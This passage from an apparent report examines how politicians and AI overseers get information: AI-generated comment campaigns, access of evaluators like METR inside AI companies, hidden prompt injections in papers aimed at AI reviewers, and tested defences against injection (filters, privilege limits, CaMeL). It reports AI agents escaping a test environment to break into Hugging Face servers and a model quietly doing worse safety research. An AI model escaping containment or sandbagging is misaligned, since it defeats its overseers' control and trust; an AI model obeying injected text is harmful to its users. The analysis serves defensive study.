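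Such a tally is useful if each letter comes from a different real person and writing takes enough effort that only people who care do it. Even then, it is a poor measure of public opinion, because people who write to politicians differ from those who don't. In the 2016 survey, congressional aides who said they gave constituents' messages great weight still misjudged local opinion badly.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

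The letters need not come from real people. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments on the Year of Vote*.

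About 8.5 million of these came from a campaign that broadband companies funded to support the repeal, which used real people's details without their consent. Another 7.7 million apparently came from a single college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student opposed the repeal and used invented names.

The broadband companies had hired marketing firms to collect the comments. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three of these firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, but criticised them for ignoring warning signs. A company that pays for public support can therefore pass forged comments to a regulator without knowing for certain that they are forged.

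A simple program can submit millions of forms, so the fraud did not require a language model. There is little reason to think the fraud decided the outcome, because the FCC's chairman had proposed the repeal before most of the comments arrived. The comments may have mattered more for making the decision look popular.

### Kreps and Kriner's experiment with AI-written letters

Mass-produced letters are easy to recognise when they all use the same words. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether a language model could write letters that passed as individually written. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that they sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, then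 OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote the rest using some of the students' letters as examples.

Kreps and Kriner compared how often legislators' offices replied. They wrote for Brookings that the response rates differed by just 2% overall and not at all on three of the six issues.

An experiment this large is good evidence that offices treated the two kinds of letter almost alike. It is weaker evidence that AI-written letters could change policy, because an office can send a standard reply without believing the letter or telling the legislator about it. Current models write far better than GPT-3 and can give every letter its own style and personal details, so the small advantage of the students' letters has probably shrunk or disappeared.

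### The southern California air-quality rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, considered rules to phase out gas-powered furnaces and water heaters. It rejected them by seven votes to five after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments.

A Los Angeles Times investigation, which GovTech republished, found from public records that those comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The regulator's staff confirmed the finding. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the local gas utility.

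Canary Media reported that Klink had praised the campaign in a sponsored magazine article, saying that CiviClick guaranteed results and met its targets early in both rounds of outreach, and that the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide". He did not answer its questions. According to SEJ's *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*, the regulator's spokesperson, Rainbow Yeung, called the total "an unusually high number".

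Klink is a consultant who was advertising his own work, so his statement needs the same caution as Linda Sun's boasts to the Chinese consulate. Two of the seven opponents would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass, and the press accounts do not identify any member whose vote the comments changed. Industry groups also applied pressure in a way that needs no AI. LAist reported that they had emailed politicians and local councils pre-written letters of opposition.

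The word "generated" is also ambiguous, since a platform can invent senders, use people's names without asking, or find real opponents and draft letters for them to approve. The press accounts do not establish how many of the named senders had agreed to their messages, or how much of the text AI wrote. Environmental and public health groups have called for an investigation into whether the opposition was largely fake.

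### When AI writes and sorts the letters

Even if all 20,000 senders were real and meant what they sent, the total would be a poor measure of how many people opposed the rules. Suppose that 300,000 people in a region favour a rule and 100,000 oppose it. If one person in 1,000 writes unprompted, the regulator receives 300 letters in favour and 100 against. If a campaign instead offers every opponent a finished letter and one in 50 accepts, the regulator receives 2,000 genuine letters against the rule and still 300 in favour. Then 87% of the letters oppose a rule that 75% of the people support.

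If the supporters hired a similar service, they would send 6,000 letters and the tally would again reflect the balance of opinion. But both sides would need similar budgets and equally good contact lists. The letters would also no longer show how much people cared, because sending one would take only a few seconds.

An office that receives thousands of letters has good reason to use AI to sort and summarise them, as the UK's Consult tool does with consultation responses. The summary might report that most correspondents oppose the rule, mainly because of its cost. That would describe the letters accurately, but the campaign may have chosen the cost argument and supplied it to 2,000 people in 2,000 different wordings. Aides could once recognise a campaign by its identical letters. When the wording varies, the sorting tool may present one organisation's argument as a view that many people reached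 independently.

A human reader would notice how many letters had arrived. Klink said the regulator's staff were not used to getting tens of thousands of emails, and their surprise was a clue that something unusual was happening. A tool that sorts 20,000 letters as easily as 200 removes that clue unless its report compares the number received with the usual number.

Some of this loss of detail predates AI. South Coast AQMD's *Comment Letters*, the regulator's public log for the proposed rules, lists many letters only in batches, such as "63 in opposition". The letters are attached, so a board member could still read them, but reading 20,000 would be harder.

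Using AI to sort letters could also be more useful than counting them. A regulator often learns more from one plumber who explains why a new type of water heater won't fit in older houses than from 1,000 people who just say no. Staff who skim a large pile can easily miss the plumber's letter, and a good sorting tool might find it. The plumber's point would be just as useful if a chatbot had helped write it, because the regulator can check it without knowing how many people agree.

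### Help for people who rarely write

Letters from invented senders inflate the count, and letters sent under stolen names can attribute to people the opposite of what they believe. A real person who asks a chatbot to turn rough notes into a letter does neither. They may need the help because they write poor English, have a disability that makes typing difficult, or don't know how to address a regulator. Companies and wealthy campaigners have always been able to pay writers, so a free assistant could let more people take part on fairer terms.

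This is the best argument for accepting letters that AI helped to write, but it is weaker when a campaign chooses whom to help than when people start the letters themselves. Klink said that CiviClick "knew the local targets who would respond" to the campaign's message. A company that contacts only likely opponents still brings new people into the debate, but it adds them to only one side.

A person can also approve a letter without much thought, as they can a petition or a printed postcard, both of which politicians have long accepted as lawful ways of expressing an opinion. But aides can see that identical postcards took each sender little effort, while 5,000 individually worded letters look as if each sender spent an evening writing.

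If an office discarded every letter that seemed AI-written, it would ignore many of the people who most needed help. It would also reject some people who had written every word themselves, while still accepting letters that a lobbyist had drafted for a client's employees to sign.

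## How overseers of AI systems get their information

Company boards, regulators, outside evaluators and internal safety teams learn about the AI systems they oversee mostly from other people's reports, much as ministers rely on chains of briefings. But the company under review usually writes or selects much of what these overseers read.

An outsider may manipulate the reviewer, the company may control what reaches the overseer, or an AI model may do the checking badly. All three have happened, but the only outsiders known to have manipulated reviewers were researchers who wanted good reviews for their own papers. Nobody has publicly documented an outsider manipulating a regulator's or an evaluator's review of an AI system.

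### Who writes the evidence

| Overseer | What they mainly read | Who writes or selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | Briefings and committee papers | The company's executives and staff |
| Regulator | Safety plans, risk reports and incident reports | Mostly the company |
| Outside evaluator | Test results, internal documents and interviews | The evaluator runs some tests, but the company decides on access |
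| Internal safety team | Test results, logs and research reports | Colleagues and, increasingly, AI models |

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It penalises false statements, but officials need another source of information to detect them. The EU's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission run its own evaluations.

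Companies also summarise outside testers' findings. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it described these findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. A regulator who reads only the system card relies on the company's account of what the testers found.

Nobody seems to have counted how much of overseers' evidence comes from AI companies, but the record of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a rough idea. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a METR paper, lists 15 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026. METR carried out 12 in partnership with the developers, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and test without permission. For the most advanced American models, evaluators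 have usually needed the developer's cooperation.

Internal safety teams have more direct access to the evidence, but management decides whether they exist. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. Dividing the work could bring in more expertise, or it could leave nobody responsible for telling the board about a risk that involves several teams.

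### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which had hindered their work, but it gave no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors who had focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats.

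Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that he had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes two incidents involving safety. In the first, Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the board had approved only one. In the second, an employee stopped a director in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, which nobody had raised in the meeting. By Hagey's account,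 the directors learned about the missing approvals only because Toner asked for the documents and another director happened to meet an employee who mentioned the test.

OpenAI's new directors gave a very different account. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, described a breakdown of trust. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. It also found that concerns about product safety had not prompted the decision. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the new directors, wrote in The Economist that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

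These replies answer part of the complaint. The launch of ChatGPT may have seemed too minor to report in advance, and directors can be badly informed without anyone intending to deceive them. But OpenAI, a party to the dispute, never published the full review. The public has to judge Altman's candour from the company's own summary, which did not settle whether what he had told the directors was accurate.

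The directors' evidence had also passed through intermediaries. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had written a 52-page memo against Altman. In a 2025 deposition, he said that most of the screenshots in it had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of her claims with the people involved. He said he had come to realize how much of what he thought he knew was second-hand. A board that stops trusting the chief executive can end up relying on evidence selected by another executive.

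### METR's work at Anthropic

Much early outside scrutiny consisted of reading what companies had written about themselves. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic assessed the danger of its own models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

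An evaluator who sees both the private and public versions of a report can tell the public when doubts have been left out. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close to two that estimate was or how unsure the company was about it.

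In October Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, much closer access to its internal information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them.

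Anthropic compares METR's role inside the company to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic has said that by 15 December it will propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

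METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. As in March and Simon's uncertainty absorption, readers got the conclusion without most of the evidence for it, but METR told them this and listed the kinds of evidence that were missing. Readers who trust METR can still learn a lot from the conclusion, but others have little means of checking it.

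Redactions sometimes matter less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which followed a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to the evaluators' conclusions, except where noted.

Anthropic also narrowed METR's autumn assessment partway through, dropping a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject, so there is no evidence that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But the public cannot verify how much computing power the company devotes to safety.

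METR took no payment, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on companies for access. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. An evaluator has a reason to be careful with a company that grants access, similar to a lobbyist's reason to stay on good terms with the aide who grants meetings. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the team member's work.

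### What a company can do by choosing the evidence

A company can mislead an evaluator without redacting or falsifying anything. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of failing each of ten independent safety tests, and the evaluator will see three of the results. If the evaluator picks the three at random, the chance that all are clean is:

0.7³ ≈ 34%

If the company picks the three results, it needs only three clean ones among the ten, and the chance of having them is about 99.8%. Three clean results are therefore some evidence that the model is safer than assumed if the evaluator picked them, but almost none if the company did, even though every result is genuine.

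If the evaluator knows that the other seven tests exist, they can ask for the results and tell readers if the company refuses. The company can still keep the results private, but readers will know that it chose to. No public evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI has picked results in this way, but a right to report refusals makes doing so harder.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also learn from a company's staff what to ask for. In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI when the company asked METR to investigate a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers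 of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a public statement in which OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI said its work required a high degree of trust, but it did not publish details of what each person had done.

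The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

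Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have permission to speak to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to send or how to send it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and an employer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. But OpenAI also has an interest in avoiding embarrassment, and the researchers have their reputations to defend. Outsiders would need to see the policies, the messages and the investigation's findings to decide between the two accounts.

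The three fired researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They feared that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, evaluators would lose information even if OpenAI had good grounds for each dismissal, because a cautious employee who doesn't know exactly which rule the three broke may tell METR as little as possible. No published evidence yet shows how OpenAI's staff have responded.

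### The assessors inside OpenAI

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can give a company time to fix a dangerous flaw, but it can also mean that a board or regulator decides before the findings come out.

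Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, from early December, on how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. It can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

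Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take complaints to the committee directly. This gives the board a source of information other than OpenAI's executives. In 2023, the directors mostly had to find such sources by chance. The arrangement works only if committee members read the findings and are willing to question management about them.

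Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models pursue hidden goals, will have six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on publication. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

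The rule on employees could keep a mistaken remark out of a public report. It also means that if an employee's statement is the only evidence of a problem, OpenAI has to agree before the public can read about it.

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that such assessments had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

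The critics are right that the pilot gives evaluators less access than was promised. But before 2026 most evaluators tested models from outside, so even this narrower access gives them evidence they could not get before. The four agreements also differ. Mowshowitz notes that METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, whereas Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which he thinks is more like contract work. A board member who hears that "four independent assessors" have examined OpenAI's models should ask what each was allowed to examine.

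### Hidden text for AI peer reviewers

Overseers also rely on published research, and the researchers who review it increasingly use AI. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 papers, mostly in computer science, that contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. Their authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were indirect prompt injections, which the papers' own authors used to try to manipulate reviews through the reviewers' AI assistants.

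One author, a professor at Waseda University, defended the hidden text as a check on "lazy reviewers" who used AI although many conferences forbade it. A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the hidden text inappropriate and said the team would withdraw its paper. Saining Xie of New York University said that a student had added such text to one of his group's papers without his knowledge.

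The Waseda professor had a point about reviewers who break the rules. But a trap only has to reveal that a reviewer used AI, and these hidden instructions also asked for a good review. Zhicheng Lin made this objection in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) and argued that such self-serving wording showed an intention to manipulate.

ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, declared that hiding text in a paper to get a favourable review was misconduct, even though it had banned reviewers from using AI to write reviews. It compared the practice to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer is not supposed to take it. In 2026 ICML itself hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, so that AI-written reviews would contain a recognisable mark. It then rejected 497 papers linked to reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but had used it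 anyway.

ICML's trap is good evidence that hidden text can affect real reviews, because people submitted the marked reviews under their own names. It does not show that a request for praise would have worked as often. Nobody has shown that hidden text earned any of the 17 papers a better score or acceptance at a conference. The count of 17 is also a poor measure of how common the practice was, since it includes only the cases that reporters found.

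A company that wanted a good safety assessment could try the same thing on a regulator that used AI to read its submissions. No such case is publicly known, and a company would risk far more than an academic if someone found the text. A company can also select favourable evidence openly, which is less risky and often legal.

### AI models as judges of safety research

An AI reviewer can give bad advice without anyone manipulating it. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a test in which models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time.

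If each pair counts once, 60% means about 55 of 92, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 50% to 70%. The best model may therefore have done little better than random guessing, which would average 46. Picking the highest scorer among several models after the fact also tends to exaggerate its ability. The human figure shows that experts disagree too, so a choice that differs from the label is not always a mistake.

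In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a score somewhat below 50% can easily be bad luck, and a drop from 60% to 50% is too small to show that newer models have worse judgment. The gap between 50% and 77% is much harder to explain by chance. Models that have proved famous mathematical conjectures apparently do not yet match safety experts' judgment about which research is worth doing, perhaps because research proposals, unlike proofs, usually can't be checked.

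A safety team could still use such a model to find missing references or spot errors in a proposal. If the team let it decide which of several hundred proposals people should read, the model might reject many of the good ones before anyone saw them. The ministry's analyst who kept six of her forty reports also controlled what the minister read, but colleagues could ask her why she had rejected the others and judge her reasons. A model can give fluent reasons even for a choice that was close to a guess.

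Models now carry out safety research as well as judge it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Such work is hard for a safety team to recognise. If a model reports that a new safeguard failed a test, the safeguard may be useless, or the model may have tested it badly. Unless someone examines the work, the team may abandon a good idea and tell the board that it didn't work.

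## Safeguards for people and for AI assistants

A leader's office needs several safeguards, because those for aides, such as vetting, do not prevent bad AI summaries, and AI assistants need their own, such as filters for hidden instructions. Many available safeguards are much better at preventing theft than at keeping false information out of a briefing.

The safeguards for AI assistants have the most precise test results, because developers can attack their own products thousands of times.

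### Marking outside text and training models to ignore it

An AI assistant's software can label a stranger's email as untrusted before the model reads it. David C notes that this can make it harder to inject instructions. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that labelling cut the success rate of injected instructions from over 50% to under 2% in their tests. But Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, including labelling, against attackers who could adapt to each one. The attackers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded against most of them in the originally reported tests.

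Developers also train models on examples of injected instructions so that the models learn to carry on with the user's task. In an email test that SecurityWeek described, one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which had been trained this way.

Newer models do far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own test, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train and to test the model, so Astra had already been trained against similar attacks.

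The security company Gray Swan developed a more independent test with British and American government institutes and AI companies. The test uses attacks that people submitted to public competitions and that worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make an assistant leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money.

| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |
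|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The GPT figures come from OpenAI's system card and the others from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so the small gap between Astra and Gemini means little. Anthropic's figures for most other developers' models were between 24% and 53%.

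A score on this test can also go out of date quickly. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's later system card, which covered nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, reported 4.8% for the same model. Some other details of the testing had changed, but the new attacks probably caused most of the increase.

Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It therefore also uses a Gray Swan attack program that learns from its failures. In 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, 56.87% of the program's attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 when Anthropic's injection filters were off. An earlier, less capable version of the program had succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios.

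Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life because the program had trained on the same scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the assistant, and each failed attempt may expose them. This reasoning holds for most criminals, but a foreign intelligence service interested in one minister would be more patient and could learn a lot by studying the same commercial product.

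Results for assistants that operate a computer screen have improved a lot during 2026. VentureBeat reported in February that attackers using up to 200 attempts had breached Claude Opus 4.6 in 57.1% of cases, even with safeguards on. In tests later in the year, attackers breached Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios, or 14%. The attackers may have differed, and 14 scenarios is a small number, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be entirely due to chance. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

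### Filters

A filter is a separate program that looks for injected instructions before the model acts on them, or for dangerous actions before the assistant carries them out. Anthropic uses both kinds, so an attacker has to get past each one.

In the 40 coding scenarios, the filter on incoming text cut the program's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the program still succeeded at least once in 36 of them. A filter like this is very useful against someone who sends one email, but much less useful against someone who can send 200 unnoticed.

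Browsing results look better. On 110 browser tasks, with ten attempts at each, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with both kinds of filter on. Without the filters, 29 attempts succeeded, spread over ten tasks. Testers had developed this fixed set of attacks against an older model, so the test is easier to pass than the coding one. Even if the tasks were a random sample, zero in 110 would be compatible with attacks succeeding on almost 3% of all such tasks.

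The quality of the filters matters too. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic found that its old safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. EchoLeak also got past the filter in Microsoft's Copilot. An office that knows only that its assistant has a filter cannot tell how well the filter works.

David C is wary of filters that search for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always reword the instruction. He advises buyers to distrust any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. A stricter filter also blocks more genuine mail. For example, a ministry's security bulletin about prompt injection may contain the phrases the filter blocks.

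Filters can also interfere with each other. Anthropic uses a different filter to prevent people from misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking, and this filter passes suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test, it passed on about 64% of the requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter meant to prevent hacking had therefore made the assistant easier to hijack. An office that relies on a model's published score needs to know which model will answer its requests.

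### Limits on what an assistant can reach and do

Some AI developers share David C's view that the flaw may never be fully removed. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Adam Gavish of Google's AI security team writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

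David C therefore recommends limits that ordinary software enforces, so that they hold even if an attacker has fooled the model. He passes on a rule from a discussion between two programmers that an assistant should have no more privileges than an outsider while it is reading something from that outsider. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email to a health minister should not be able to search the minister's files or send mail in the minister's name, because the stranger can't do those things.

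The programmer Simon Willison warns that theft becomes possible when a system has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

The hard part of preventing leaks is finding every route by which data can leave. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a flaw in a commercial email assistant. If a user just asked for a summary of recent mail, an injected instruction could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker. A rule limited which outside sites the assistant could contact, but one permitted site could store the data it received. The company fixed the flaw.

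Limits also make an assistant less useful. If it can't read the minister's calendar while handling outside mail, an aide has to answer invitations. Some outgoing channels also have to stay open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an assistant may send email at all, an injected instruction can still make it leak sensitive data in a plausible email.

An office can keep such a route open but require a person to approve each use. Google has built a confirmation step into Gemini as one of its defences. OpenAI measured the effect of telling its models when to stop and ask the user, using office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. These tasks tested for mistakes and overreach by the models more than for resistance to attackers.

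| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without and with the approval policy | GPT-6 Astra, without and with the approval policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal but made little difference to Astra overall, and none to its data leaks. In this test the policy was an instruction, which a model can misjudge or ignore. Software that blocks a payment until somebody approves it gives firmer protection, as long as that person reads the request. An aide who must approve 60 harmless steps a day will probably stop reading the requests.

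### CaMeL

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a design that keeps outside text away from the part of an assistant that chooses the actions. One language model, the planner, receives the user's request but no outside documents, and writes out the steps in advance as a short program. A second model, the reader, extracts information from the documents but cannot take any action. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of information came from, and checks before each action whether information from that source may be used in that way.

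Suppose an aide asks the assistant to summarise a drug wholesaler's email and send the summary to the minister's private secretary. The planner writes three steps: find the email, have the reader summarise it, and send the summary to the private secretary's address. An instruction in the email to forward the minister's inbox to a stranger has no effect, because the plan contains no such step.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that the design suits organisations that use commercial models, because they cannot retrain those models but can control the software around them. However, the design limits what the assistant can do. In Debenedetti and colleagues' test, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while an unprotected system completed 84%. The design is least suited to requests such as "do what the attaché's email asks", where the steps depend on a document's contents.

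*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the guarantee to several assistants working together and describes how outsiders can still affect which branches of the plan the assistant follows, though they cannot add steps to it. If an aide tells the assistant to put urgent emails on top of the minister's folder and the rest at the bottom, a lobbyist can get an email to the top by making it sound urgent, which may be all the lobbyist wants.

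### Why a protected assistant can still give a false summary

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates two kinds of prompt injection. Some attacks give the assistant a different task. Others leave the task unchanged but supply false content, so the assistant still treats its work as what the user asked for. CaMeL's fixed plan blocks the first kind. In the wholesaler example, the plan guarantees that the summary goes only to the private secretary, but the reader may still have written down a false figure.

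Limits on actions can stop an assistant from stealing a file or paying a bill because the software can forbid those actions. The software has to allow the assistant to write a summary, since that is its task. Forcepoint's altered email would have produced the same false amount in an assistant that could only write text. Such an assistant could have no confidentiality failures and still regularly cause integrity failures.

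The developers' success rates quoted here therefore do not measure how often an outsider can make an assistant mislead its user about a document. Gray Swan's benchmark counts harmful actions, such as leaking data and making unauthorised payments. A model that resists 99% of those attacks may still repeat a forged email thread in its summary, since repeating a document's contents is not in itself a harmful action.

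Requiring approval has the same weakness. If an assistant reports that a supplier has changed its bank details, the official who approves the payment is relying on that report. The official needs to check the claim with the supplier.

### Confirming requests and protecting accounts

The simplest check is to contact the supposed sender through a channel the recipient already knows, such as a phone number from an old contact list. It has to differ from the channel the request came through, because an intruder who controls an account can confirm their own message. DePetris discovered that his commission was false by contacting Jenny Town, and contacting her would have worked however well the email was written.

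This check catches impostors, but it does not help against a real colleague who has hidden loyalties or an honest one who has been misinformed. If Linda Sun's colleagues had telephoned her about the Taiwanese invitation, the call would have confirmed her identity but not exposed any hidden loyalty.

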